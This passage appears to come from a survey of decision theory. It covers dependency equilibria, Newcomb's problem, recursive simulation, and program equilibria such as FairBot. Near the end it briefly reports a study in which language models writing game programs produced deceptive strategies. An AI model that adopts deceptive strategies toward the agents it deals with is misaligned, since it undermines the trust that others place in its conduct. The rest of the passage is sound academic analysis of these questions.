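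Spohn uses the same payoffs as Soares and Fallenstein. If the players are Ann and Bob, Ann's expected payoff from cooperating is 2c, where c is the probability that Bob cooperates given that she does. Her expected payoff from defecting is 1 + 2d, where d is the probability that he cooperates given that she defects. If she gives both acts positive probability, then c − d must be one half.

Spohn finds two families of such equilibria. In one, both players cooperate with the same probability x, which can be anything from 0 to 1:

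| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | x(1 + x)/2 | x(1 − x)/2 |
| Ann defects | x(1 − x)/2 | (1 − x)(2 − x)/2 |

Each player's expected payoff is 1 + x. If x is 0.5, both cooperate with probability 0.375, both defect with probability 0.375, and each player is the only one to defect with probability 0.125. Each player's expected payoff is then 1.5. In the other family, the players' expected payoffs differ. At one extreme, joint cooperation, joint defection and Ann defecting while Bob cooperates each have probability one third, so Ann's expected payoff is 2 and Bob's is 1.

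Joint cooperation is the case x = 1. If Ann is certain to cooperate, the probability of Bob's act given that she defects is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero. Spohn therefore calls a distribution an equilibrium if it is the limit of distributions that give every outcome positive probability, and the inequalities hold in that limit. Suppose both players almost always cooperate, and nearly all of the remaining probability is on both defecting. Then Ann expects almost 2 if she cooperates and almost 1 if she defects, so cooperating meets this condition.

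He proves a general version of this. Any pair of definite acts that is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. In the proof, departures from the pair are rare, and when one player moves to the Nash equilibrium, the other does too. Joint cooperation therefore depends on what Ann believes would go along with an act she will certainly not choose, and the equilibrium distribution doesn't specify that.

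### Where the correlation comes from

Spohn agrees that the players' acts can't cause each other. He explains the apparent loop, like the shadow arrow in Newcomb's problem, as the result of a simplified model that leaves out a common cause. An ordinary model of a game leaves out both players' decision situations. He supposes that these situations have a joint cause and calls the players' acts entangled.

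For the first family, it is easy to build an acyclic model that fits this account, with neither player's act influencing the other's. Half the time, a single random draw decides for both players, and otherwise each has a separate draw. Every draw yields cooperation with probability x. Both players then cooperate with probability x/2 + x²/2, or x(1 + x)/2, and the model also matches the other three entries in the table.

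The equilibrium in the same model is fragile. If Ann overrides her draw and defects, Bob still cooperates with probability x, so she gets 1 + 2x on average instead of 1 + x, or 3 instead of 2 when x = 1. Spohn accepts this. In his view, each player can either drop the correlation and defect, or keep to it and have a reason to cooperate, so cooperation is rationally possible but not required.

A later manuscript by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, also titled *Dependency Equilibria*, responds to an objection from causal decision theory. The objection is that a player who is choosing treats her act as an intervention, so in her model it has no causes and can't share one with another player's act. If she still takes her choice as evidence about the other player's, that looks like magical thinking. The manuscript repeats Spohn's claim that a player's beliefs and desires cause her act, and adds that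 two players' beliefs have plenty of time to influence each other before either chooses. The prisoners in the original story had a long criminal career together, and they need not discard what they learned about each other when the police put them in separate cells.

This reply shows that the correlation can exist without a loop. Whether Ann should rely on it while choosing is a separate question that depends on the same dispute as Spohn's argument for one-boxing. The manuscript notes that dependency equilibria rest on evidential decision theory as Nash equilibria rest on causal decision theory, but denies being committed to the evidential view, because it explains the correlation causally.

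Spohn also compares his approach with the "mirror principle", which says that people in the same situation act in the same way. If both players accept it, only joint cooperation and joint defection are possible, and both prefer joint cooperation. Spohn accepts the conclusion but finds the argument too quick, because joint defection satisfies the principle equally well. The principle is also hard to apply when the players' situations differ, as those of an agent and a predictor do, whereas dependency equilibria don't require symmetry.

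Economists met a similar problem in models of two competing firms. In conjectural variations models, each firm assumes that the other's output will respond to its own. According to Spohn, the economist James Friedman concluded that this assumption makes no sense for simultaneous decisions in a single period, and read the models as simplified descriptions of a process over many periods. Spohn thinks a common cause might make sense of the single-period reading, but leaves the question open.

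### Too many equilibria

Every game with a Nash equilibrium has a dependency equilibrium, because Spohn's definition counts all Nash equilibria as dependency equilibria. So if players can randomise, the contrary agent's problem of having no solution doesn't arise. The copying agent's problem of having more than one solution remains, on a larger scale. In the prisoner's dilemma, x can take any value between 0 and 1, and the definition doesn't favour any of them. Spohn calls joint cooperation especially interesting because no other equilibrium gives either player more. This gives the players a reason to hope for joint cooperation, but neither can bring it about alone, because each controls only one act.

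Knowing how strongly the acts depend on each other would tell us which act is better. With Spohn's payoffs, cooperating is better when c − d is above one half, and defecting is better when it is below. The opponent who matches the agent 80% of the time gives a difference of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so cooperating is better. With the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, the difference needs to exceed only 0.001, the ratio of the $1,000 to the $1,000,000. If it is exactly 0.001, the players can cooperate with any probability x, and each expects $1,000 + $999,000 × x. The strength of the dependence has to come from outside the definition, for instance from the common cause or the players' past.

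Spohn and colleagues offer two accounts of how players could reach an equilibrium. In the first, players reach one if they know the game, each other's rationality and each other's entangled beliefs, and know that the others know these things too. The second describes simple rules by which deliberating players revise their beliefs. If those beliefs settle, the players may reach a dependency equilibrium. The first account takes the entangled beliefs as given, so it can't explain why the players hold those beliefs and not others.

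Mathematicians have since worked out how large the set of equilibria is. *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (Portakal and Sturmfels, 2022) defines the Spohn variety as the set of solutions to the equations that make each player's conditional payoffs equal across that player's acts. The Nash equilibria among them are the solutions in which the players' acts are independent. For two players with two acts each, the solutions normally form a curve. For three such players they form a four-dimensional set, and for ten players the dimension is 1,013, although not every solution consists of genuine probabilities. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) contrasts these large sets with Nash equilibria, which are typically isolated points, and uses an intermediate concept in which a graph specifies which players may depend on each other. The graph reduces the number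 of equilibria, but the modeller has to supply it. Spohn called the calculations a messy business, and the package described in *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025) now automates part of the work by computing the equations for a given game.

Mathematicians also disagree about which extreme cases count. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency Equilibria*, draw the equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma inside a tetrahedron whose corners are the four outcomes. One curve runs from joint cooperation to joint defection, as in Spohn's first family. Their definition also admits the two corners where one player cooperates and the other defects. Spohn's definition excludes these corners, because defecting would give the exploited player at least 1 instead of 0. The corners qualify only because Portakal and Windisch allow the sequences approaching them to contain numbers that aren't probabilities.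 With Spohn's payoffs, the other player would have to cooperate with "probability" −0.5 when the exploited player defects. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) points out that a stricter definition is too narrow because it excludes some Nash equilibria.

Approaches other than Spohn's can also have several equilibria. *entangled equilibria and the twin prisoners dilemma*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends Nash equilibrium to players who cooperate because each believes the other is similar, without predicting each other. One example worked out in the discussion there has three equilibria.

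Spohn's general result also applies to Newcomb's problem if we ignore the 1% error and treat the predictor as a second player who earns 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. The only Nash equilibrium is two-boxing with a forecast of two-boxing, which gives the agent $1,000 and the predictor 1. One-boxing with a forecast of one-boxing gives them $1,000,000 and 1, which is at least as good for both, so it is also a dependency equilibrium. The loop model allowed the same two outcomes for a copying agent facing a perfect predictor, and neither model's equations determine which one occurs.

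## What does the model recommend if the mutual simulation is unrolled into steps?

Unlike the equations of a loop, a simulation that someone runs must return one answer, because each step uses the result of an earlier one. The unrolled model represents those steps explicitly, with a separate act and forecast for each level.

Put the real agent at level n. The real predictor simulates an agent at level n − 1, which consults a simulated predictor, which simulates an agent at level n − 2. The chain ends at level 0, where the simulated agent can't look any deeper and returns a default answer b, either 1 or 0:

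```
A₀ := b
Pₖ := Aₖ₋₁       for k = 1, 2, …, n
Aₖ := F(Pₖ)      for k = 1, 2, …, n
P  := |Pₙ − N|
U  := 1,000,000 × P + 1,000 × (1 − Aₙ)
```

Aₙ is the real act. The real agent computes the forecast by running the predictor's program, which is deterministic, so the agent and the predictor get the same Pₙ. The error N occurs only when the predictor fills the real box, so the agent can't foresee it. Starting from b and working upwards gives each variable exactly one value, under any policy and any intervention.

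### A fixed number of levels

With two or more levels and a default of one-boxing (b = 1), the average payoffs are:

| Policy | n is even | n is odd |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Copying agent | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Contrary agent | $10,000 | $991,000 |

The two policies that don't depend on the forecast don't depend on b either. The copying agent passes b up the chain unchanged, so with b = 0 it earns only $11,000. The contrary agent reverses the answer at every level, so its act depends on whether the number of levels is even or odd, and adding one level can raise its earnings by $981,000. Setting b = 0 swaps its earnings for even and odd numbers of levels.

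Unlike the loop model, the unrolled model always has a solution for a contrary agent, because its equations don't require the forecast to be right. Pₙ is always wrong about this agent, so the box matches the act only in the 1% of cases where the predictor fills it incorrectly.

Nobody needs to choose b deliberately. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a forum post, describes a predictor that simulates itself with less and less computing power until the deepest copy crashes. The copy above it predicts what would happen after a crash, the next copy predicts what would happen given that prediction, and so on. Adding layers doesn't always bring the prediction closer to a fixed point, meaning a forecast that comes true once people know it. The post presents each layer as one step closer, but a contrary agent's answers alternate between 1 and 0 however many layers there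 are.

### Stopping at random

The dependence on even and odd disappears if nobody fixes the depth in advance. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. His solution to the prisoner's dilemma was a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so even a trivial difference between two programs makes them defect. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that doesn't need an identical opponent. As *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes it, the program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result.

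When two such programs meet, each simulates the other until one happens to stop and cooperate, and then every level above copies that answer. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a repeated-game strategy that starts by cooperating and then does whatever the opponent did in the last round.

The same device works in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that an agent that consults the forecast first stops with probability e and returns b, and otherwise runs the predictor, which runs the agent again. Let x be the probability that a run of the agent's program one-boxes. Every run faces the same odds, so x has to satisfy:

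```
x = e × b + (1 − e) × x          for the copying agent
x = e × b + (1 − e) × (1 − x)    for the contrary agent
```

The copying agent's equation has the single solution x = b. The contrary agent's solution is

x = (e × b + 1 − e) / (2 − e),

which is about 0.53 when e = 0.1 and b = 1. As e shrinks, x approaches one half for either value of b, which is where a contrary agent ends up with a reflective oracle. There is always exactly one solution, because each extra level multiplies the influence of whatever lies below it by 1 − e, so the influence of distant levels dies out.

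With e = 0.1 and b = 1, the copying agent still earns $990,000 on average and the contrary agent earns about $526,000. The contrary agent's figure assumes that its own run of the predictor and the predictor's real run use separate random numbers, so the forecast matches its act about half the time. If both runs used the same random numbers, the agent would learn the real forecast and defy it unless it stopped first, and the forecast would match its act only about 6% of the time.

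The agent's program runs 1/e times on average, or ten times when e = 0.1, and *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, another forum post, complains that the run times can be long. A larger e shortens them but makes the agent more likely to return b without checking anything. Against a predictor that never fills the box, a copying agent with b = 1 and e = 0.1 would one-box a tenth of the time and lose $100 on average.

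We also need to show that the programs halt. The agent above has a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 38,000, of still running after 100 levels, and this chance approaches zero as the number of levels grows. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* treats the random choices as an endless string of input bits and notes that formally proving the program halts against itself may be subtle. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives conditions under which a different kind of program also halts with probability 1 against opponents that stop at random.

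### Programs that look for proofs

Instead of running the predictor, an agent could try to prove what the predictor will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses this approach to avoid the endless regress of two programs that run each other. Its program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBot always cooperates when it plays against itself, although joint defection also looks consistent.

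Their argument carries over to Newcomb's problem. Leave the 1% error aside for the moment. Let the agent one-box exactly when it can prove that the box is full, and let the predictor fill the box exactly when it can prove that the agent one-boxes. The argument needs Löb's theorem, which holds that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself. Take S to be "the agent one-boxes and the box is full":

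1. A proof of S would give a proof of each half.
2. With a proof that the box is full, the agent one-boxes. With a proof that the agent one-boxes, the predictor fills the box.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, because it only uses the definitions of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S.

Both programs therefore find their proofs, and the agent gets the million. The search could go on forever if no proof existed, but Barasz and colleagues note that a version that checks proofs only up to a certain length also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same derivation to show that two FairBots form a Nash equilibrium.

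Logicians can also work out such cases level by level, which makes the resemblance to a simulation clearer. At any level, "provable" means "true at every lower level". Nothing lies below level 0, so every statement counts as provable there. The programs' real behaviour is the value that each statement keeps from some level onwards. This table compares the agent above with a contrary one, which one-boxes only when it cannot prove that the box is full:

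| Level | Agent one-boxes if it proves the box full | Agent one-boxes if it cannot prove the box full |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One-boxes, box full | Two-boxes, box full |
| 1 | One-boxes, box full | Two-boxes, box empty |
| 2 | One-boxes, box full | One-boxes, box empty |
| 3 and above | One-boxes, box full | One-boxes, box empty |

The contrary agent settles on one-boxing, but the box is empty except when the 1% filling error fills it, so the agent earns $10,000 on average. The answer is unique, but the prediction is wrong. To predict one-boxing, the predictor would have to prove that the agent's search fails, and Peano Arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove that any particular statement is unprovable in Peano Arithmetic.

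Giving the predictor stronger axioms doesn't help. If it proved that the agent would one-box, it would fill the box. The agent could then prove that the box is full by retracing the predictor's search, and would take both boxes, so the predictor would have proved something false.

The starting level acts like a default answer of "yes" to whatever the programs try to prove. Suppose instead that the agent two-boxes exactly when it proves the box empty, and that the predictor leaves the box empty exactly when it proves two-boxing. By Löb's theorem, the agent then two-boxes and the predictor leaves the box empty. This agent also tries to match the forecast, but it averages $11,000 instead of $990,000.

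Both searches fail if the agent looks for a proof that the box is full while the predictor looks for a proof of two-boxing, because each would have to prove that the other finds nothing. The predictor then fills the box by default, and the agent takes both boxes by default, averaging $991,000.

Barasz and colleagues prove that such programs always determine a unique outcome if each responds only to what it can prove about the other's actions. They contrast this with earlier work by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in which strategies respond directly to each other's outputs and there are often several consistent outcomes or none, as in the loop model.

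FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates. The equivalent in Newcomb's problem is one-boxing when the predictor fills the box for everybody, which gives up $1,000. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An agent built this way would one-box only if it could also prove that a committed two-boxer would find the box empty.

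The two sides don't need to use the same method. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that a program that searches for proofs can cooperate in equilibrium with one that simulates its opponent with a random chance of stopping. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* studies simulation rather than proof search because proofs are hard to find when the opponent isn't easy to interpret, such as a large neural network.

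### Which level to intervene on

In the unrolled model, do(Aₙ = a) sets only the real act. The forecast comes from Aₙ₋₁, which the intervention doesn't change, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every policy and every depth. The intervention do(F = f) replaces the policy at every level, which makes always one-boxing better than always two-boxing by $979,000, as in the common-cause model with a predictor that reads the policy.

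If the policy ignores the forecast, the arrows from each Pₖ to Aₖ have no effect and can be removed. The policy F then influences the real act directly and the forecast through the simulated act Aₙ₋₁. In this case, the unrolled model is a common-cause model that also includes the simulation through which the policy influences the forecast.

The unrolled model adds something new only for policies that use the forecast. With a fixed odd depth and b = 1, intervening on the policy ranks the contrary agent highest, at $991,000. This agent exploits a predictor whose number of levels it happens to know. With random stopping and e = 0.1, this advantage disappears, and always one-boxing and copying tie for first.

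Intervening on Aₙ₋₁ alone to make the simulated agent one-box would also greatly increase the real agent's expected payoff. The real box would be full 99% of the time, compared with 1% if the simulated agent two-boxed, and the real agent would still make its own choice. No agent at level n can make this intervention, but an agent may not know whether it is at level n or level n − 1.

### An agent that doesn't know its level

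Radford Neal, a statistician, argues in *When to take one box, when to take two* that an almost perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail. He assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, so the simulated participant is conscious and cannot tell from its experience that it is a simulation. David Lewis wrote in 1979 that simulation was the predictive process "par excellence", and Neal finds it strange that neither Lewis nor several later writers noticed this consequence.

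Let s be the probability that the agent is the simulation. If it is, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If it isn't, one-boxing gives up $1,000. For causal decision theory, the advantage of one-boxing is:

s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000.

With s = 1/2, the advantage is $499,500, and it is positive whenever s is greater than 1/1001. Allowing for the 1% filling error reduces the $1,000,000 to $980,000 and raises the threshold to 1/981.

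The calculation doesn't involve backward causation, because an agent that is the simulation acts before the predictor decides. A reply to a commenter's objection made this point under *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post that independently made the same case. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) similarly distinguishes this argument from Spohn's and from functional decision theory. In those accounts the agent's choice influences both the act and the forecast, whereas here the agent influences only one of them and doesn't know which.

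Neal's causal figure is about half the evidential one, which is close to $999,000, because a causal agent counts only what its own act brings about, while an evidential agent also counts its choice as evidence that its counterpart chooses the same way. Two agents are in this position, and if both one-box, their separate contributions of $499,500 add up to $999,000.

In a deeper chain, the agent might be at any of several levels. If it expects the agents at other levels to ignore the forecast, only the act directly below the top affects what is in the box. An agent that thought it was equally likely to be at any of ten levels would gain 0.1 × $980,000 − 0.1 × $1,000 = $97,900 by one-boxing, so extra levels reduce the advantage without reversing it.

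The value of the probability s is controversial. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time because it tosses a coin, filling the box at random on heads and simulating the agent on tails. If the agent gives heads and tails equal probability, and splits the probability of tails equally between its real and simulated selves, then s is 1/4. If it instead counts the copies of itself that it expects to exist, then s is 1/3, because over many tosses one copy in three is simulated.

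Philosophers have debated these two answers, known as halfing and thirding, since the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a person wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and must say how likely heads is. Choosing between them makes little difference in Newcomb's problem. For a 99% predictor that simulates the agent 98% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, halfing gives 0.49 and thirding about 0.495, both far above the threshold.

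### When the simulated act isn't decisive

The threshold applies only if a change in one simulated act changes the forecast. Neal also describes a predictor that runs three simulations and forecasts what the majority do. Suppose that the agent is equally likely to be the real participant or any of the three simulations, and that it expects every other copy to one-box with probability p. Its act is decisive only if it is a simulation and the other two simulations disagree, so the advantage of one-boxing is:

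3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000.

If the agent expects its copies to always two-box, then p = 0 and one-boxing costs it $250 on average. Always two-boxing is therefore ratifiable, even though the agent is 75% sure that it is a simulation. Always one-boxing isn't ratifiable, because an agent that expects its copies to always one-box also does $250 better by two-boxing.

The agent is indifferent between the acts when p is about 0.99983, so it can choose at random with that probability and have no reason to regret the result. Seen from the outside, this policy also has the highest average payoff, $1,000,000.08. Neal points out the extra eight cents because they show that the real and simulated participants shouldn't think of themselves as a single person who must make a single choice.

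Cooper and colleagues prove that if a situation depends on the agent's policy as though others were sampling acts from simulated copies of the agent, the policy that is best in advance is always ratifiable for a causal agent that uses thirding. Worse policies can be ratifiable too. In their version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the other twin decides twice, each time by simulating the agent three times, and the agent benefits only if the twin cooperates both times. The agent has six simulated copies, so its probability of being real is 1/7. Three policies are ratifiable: always defecting, cooperating with probability 0.88, and cooperating with probability 0.36. The 0.88 policy has the highest expected payoff of all policies, and the 0.36 policy has the lowest.

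Their methods also require the dependence to be continuous, so that a small change in the agent's probabilities never makes a large difference to what the others do. This excludes a predictor that forecasts whichever act is more likely. Cooper and colleagues show that in some discontinuous cases, no reasonable way of assigning probabilities to being a simulation makes causal decision theory always agree with the best policy.

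### Whose money the simulated agent cares about

All these calculations assume that the simulated agent wants the real one to be rich. The simulated agent never spends any money, and its simulation ends soon after it decides. If it doesn't care about the real agent, its choice makes no difference to it, so it should decide as though it were real. Causal decision theory then recommends two-boxing again, as Neal acknowledges. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* also concedes that the theory may fail in this case.

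Neal replies that such indifference would be bizarre, because the simulation has almost the same thoughts as the real participant and can't be sure that it isn't the real one. He also doubts that the indifference is coherent. A person changes from minute to minute, so somebody who cared only about "me" in so narrow a sense would have no reason to care about their own future self.

This reply shows that it is natural for the simulation to care about the real agent, but the argument needs that concern to be part of the problem. One of Neal's own conditions for a valid Newcomb problem is that no participant wishes to affect what another receives. If the simulation is a separate conscious being, as he holds, this condition seems to exclude its concern for the real participant. The analogy with a future self is also imperfect, because people usually expect to become their future selves, whereas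 the simulation has no such future and the real agent doesn't remember being the simulation.

A simulated agent might also care about the simulated money in front of it. Taking both simulated boxes would then get it $1,000 more in simulated money, just as taking both real boxes gets the real agent $1,000 more, so causal decision theory would recommend two-boxing at every level.

The proviso is easier to defend for an artificial agent, because its designer can choose its goals. According to the forum post, a designer would want an agent to act for its real counterpart. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) make the same assumption for the same reason in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*. They contrast it with Adam Elga's story of Dr. Evil, who is threatened with the torture of simulated copies of himself. That threat has no effect on an agent that cares only about the real world.

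Other objections concern the probability s. Somebody who is sure of being conscious and thinks that simulations can't be can set s to zero and take both boxes. *Against Self-Location* (2024) distinguishes two ways of being certain that one isn't a simulation. One can be certain that "I am one of the observers who are not simulated", or that "no simulation could have experiences like mine". We can judge the second claim from a third-person point of view, using hypotheses about what simulations can experience. If probabilities for the first make no sense, there is no value of s to compare with 1/1001.

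### Simulations that both players watch

In the cases so far, one side simulates the other in private. Kovarik and colleagues instead give two players in a prisoner's dilemma a device that simulates their whole interaction and shows the result to both before they choose. If the simulated players have no such device, the real players still defect, because they see a simulation and so know that they are real.

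The device therefore has to work inside the simulations as well. At each level it has a fixed probability, say 1%, of failing to run, in which case the players there must act immediately. Otherwise it simulates the whole set-up, including any further simulations, and the players see everything that happened in the simulations below before they act. Only choices at the top level count towards the payoffs.

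Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to a repeated game, meaning that the same strategies give the same expected payoffs in both. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real choice to the last. If the device runs with probability r, the chance of exactly k simulations is rᵏ(1 − r), which is also the weight that round k + 1 receives in an endless game where players discount each later round by the factor r.

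The results on what rational players can achieve in repeated games therefore carry over. Both players could cooperate as long as every simulation below them shows cooperation, and defect otherwise. With the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma above, a player who defects gets $1,001,000 if the choice is real. If it is a simulation, both players defect at every level above it and the real player gets $1,000. Defecting therefore yields $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × r on average, so cooperating is at least as good whenever r is 0.001 or more. With Spohn's payoffs, r must be at least one half. In both games, this threshold equals the minimum strength of dependence between the players' acts in a dependency equilibrium, but here an ordinary chain of observations creates the dependence.

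The same strategy works if one player is Newcomb's predictor, which is rewarded for accuracy and forecasts one-boxing until a lower-level simulation shows the agent two-boxing. The agent one-boxes for an ordinary causal reason, because a predictor at a higher level may be simulating it. Kovarik and colleagues note that, unlike cooperation between similar agents, this doesn't depend on how one resolves Newcomb's problem. The simulated agents must, however, care about the real payoffs and be unable to tell that they are simulated.

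The dispute between halfers and thirders mostly doesn't matter here. Every player sees how many simulations lie below, and no two players in the same chain see the same number, so a player never faces the same decision twice. Thirding and one version of halfing therefore both give rⁿ(1 − r) as the probability of being n levels below reality, whatever the player has seen. With a 1% chance of refusal, r is 0.99, so each player is 99% sure of being in a simulation.

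Players stop cooperating if they know a limit on the depth of simulation. Suppose the device can run at most three times. Players who see three simulations below them know that they are real, so they defect. Players who see two know that anyone above them will defect anyway, so they defect too, and the same reasoning applies to players who see one or none. Kovarik and colleagues show that a limited budget makes the game equivalent to a finitely repeated one. Joint defection is then the only equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, although finite repetition can still help in some other games.

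Unlimited depth leaves too many equilibria. If r is high enough, any payoffs the players could jointly achieve are equilibrium payoffs, provided each player gets more than the others could hold them down to. Joint defection also remains an equilibrium, and one player can extort the other, for instance by insisting on defecting while the other cooperates whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. Kovarik and colleagues expect players to agree to use the device only if all of them gain from it.

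Program games have a similar surplus of equilibria. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that any equilibrium of the original game remains one when players submit programs, because each player can submit a program that always plays their part in it. The paper also introduces partial transparency, in which a program receives only a belief about its opponent's program instead of the source code. This is closer to the position of a predictor that is right 99% of the time. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs and found cooperative, payoff-maximising and deceptive strategies among them.

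A simulation is easiest to make indistinguishable from reality when the agent receives little information. Kovarik and colleagues describe two donors who each give a trusted third party a program that decides how much to donate. The program's only input is the list of amounts from the simulations below it, so a simulated run looks exactly like the real one. If the programs had to log in to their owners' bank accounts to make the donations, the third party would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

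## What if the agent can compute the prediction before it chooses?

Two sides can simulate each other only if both have enough computing time. Scriven's argument that a determined subject can defy any forecast assumes that both do. Lewis and Richardson rejected this assumption in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966).

Scriven's defiant subject, called the avoider, learns the forecast by repeating the predictor's calculation, and then defies it. The predictor can't get the forecast right by expecting this and reversing it, because the avoider repeats the reversal too and defies the final forecast.

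### Both calculations have to finish

Scriven wanted to show that the avoider is unpredictable in principle, so the predictor in his argument has to be as good as any predictor could be. It needs perfect knowledge of the facts and laws, the ability to calculate without mistakes, and enough time to finish calculating. Otherwise its failure would show only that this predictor wasn't good enough. The avoider needs the same three things to repeat the calculation.

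The predictor and the avoider can both have perfect knowledge and make no mistakes. But the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven's argument works only if some pair of amounts lets both finish. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise. They find no reason to accept it, and see the fact that it leads to Scriven's conclusion as a reason to reject it.

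| | Avoider finishes | Avoider doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor finishes | The avoider defies the forecast | The forecast is true |
| Predictor doesn't finish | The predictor can only guess, and the avoider defies the guess | Both sides guess |

If the premise is false, the top left case never happens.

Lewis and Richardson accept that for any given avoider, some predictor could do enough calculation to finish, and that for any given predictor, some avoider could. It is easy to mistake these claims for the premise that the same predictor and avoider could both finish against each other, which they don't imply. Lewis and Richardson compare the situation to an arms race, in which each country's need for weapons depends on the other's stock and there may be no pair of stocks that satisfies both.

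Scriven could reply that the avoider has no time limit and postpones its choice until it has finished calculating, so no predictor could do enough calculation. Lewis and Richardson allow the avoider any limit, however high, but not the absence of a limit. If an avoider could be unlimited, so could a predictor. If either finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So the premise could be false only if neither ever finished, and Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

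An agent and a predictor can't both simulate each other in full and finish. Suppose the agent's program takes a steps and the predictor's takes p steps. If the agent runs the predictor to the end and then does anything further, a is greater than p. If the predictor does the same to the agent, p is greater than a. These can't both be true, so the question is which calculation ends first. Only one side can simulate its opponent in full. The other has to use a method that takes less computation, such as the default answers of the unrolled models or general reasoning about how its opponent works. Two programs that look for proofs about each other, like a pair of FairBots, can both finish.

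### A predictor the agent can outcompute

In Newcomb's problem, an agent with more computing power than the predictor can lose the million because of that advantage, even if it isn't trying to defy the prediction. Gary Drescher described a case of this that decision theorists call "agent simulates predictor". In his version, which the forum post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses, the predictor doesn't run the agent. It knows only the agent's decision theory and how much computing power the agent has. The agent can run the predictor's whole program. It follows updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal, which rates policies much as functional decision theory does.

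The reasoning on the two sides goes like this:

1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns the forecast.
2. The forecast now has probability 1, and it keeps that probability whichever act the agent considers.
3. With the forecast fixed, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, so the agent two-boxes.
4. The predictor can work out steps 1 to 3 without running the agent, because they hold for either forecast. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.

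The forecast and the agent's simulation of it are both right, and the agent gets $1,000. With the standing 1% chance that the box is filled wrongly, which the agent can't foresee, it averages $11,000. An agent that the predictor could expect to one-box would average $990,000.

An updateless agent one-boxes in the transparent problem because it disregards its observations. Disregarding observations doesn't help here. The agent deduced the forecast from the predictor's program without observing anything, so it still has everything it calculated.

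Vladimir Slepnev made the problem mathematically precise in a 2011 post, *Example decision theory problem*. He gave one side more computing power and the other stronger axioms. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* uses Peano Arithmetic as the weaker system and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as the stronger one. ZFC proves that everything provable in Peano Arithmetic is true. For each payoff from $1,001,000 down to $0, the agent looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to that payoff, and it takes the first act for which it finds one.

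Suppose the predictor has unlimited time and uses Peano Arithmetic, while the agent uses ZFC and checks only proofs up to a certain length. The agent's program always stops, so the predictor can prove what the agent does by tracing the program step by step. The agent can't follow the predictor's unlimited search, but it can prove in ZFC that the predictor will forecast one-boxing if and only if the agent one-boxes. One-boxing therefore pays $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it one-boxes.

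If the two methods are swapped, the predictor's program always stops, and the agent can follow it to the end. If the box is full, the agent proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. If the box is empty, the agent proves that two-boxing pays $1,000, finds nothing better, and again takes both boxes. The predictor can prove all of this quickly in ZFC, so it leaves the box empty.

A commenter under the post points out that the agent's axioms don't establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that this agent is right to two-box. The commenter still worries that the agent proves "if I one-box, I get $0" and doesn't prove "if I one-box, I get $1,000,000". The $0 statement is true because the box is empty, but the box is empty only because the agent two-boxes. Soares and Fallenstein describe a related weakness of proof search. Once the search has proved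 that a program won't choose some option, it can prove that choosing it would lead to any result, because a conditional statement with a false condition is always true. When used to rate the options of a program that always picks the lowest of three payoffs, the method may name the middle one as the best.

*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, removes the limits on proof length. One side has a halting oracle, a device that reveals whether any ordinary program stops. The other has weaker axioms and a second-level oracle, which does the same for programs that can themselves consult a halting oracle. As before, the agent one-boxes if the predictor has the second-level oracle and two-boxes if the agent has it. The proofs are cleaner, but the agent's problem remains, which shows that it doesn't come from any particular time limit.

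### Which arrows the order of computation allows

Let y be the forecast that the predictor's program Q returns, and let Q(F) be whatever its limited reasoning about the policy F produces:

```
y := Q(F)
A := F(y)
P := |y − N|
U := 1,000,000 × P + 1,000 × (1 − A)
```

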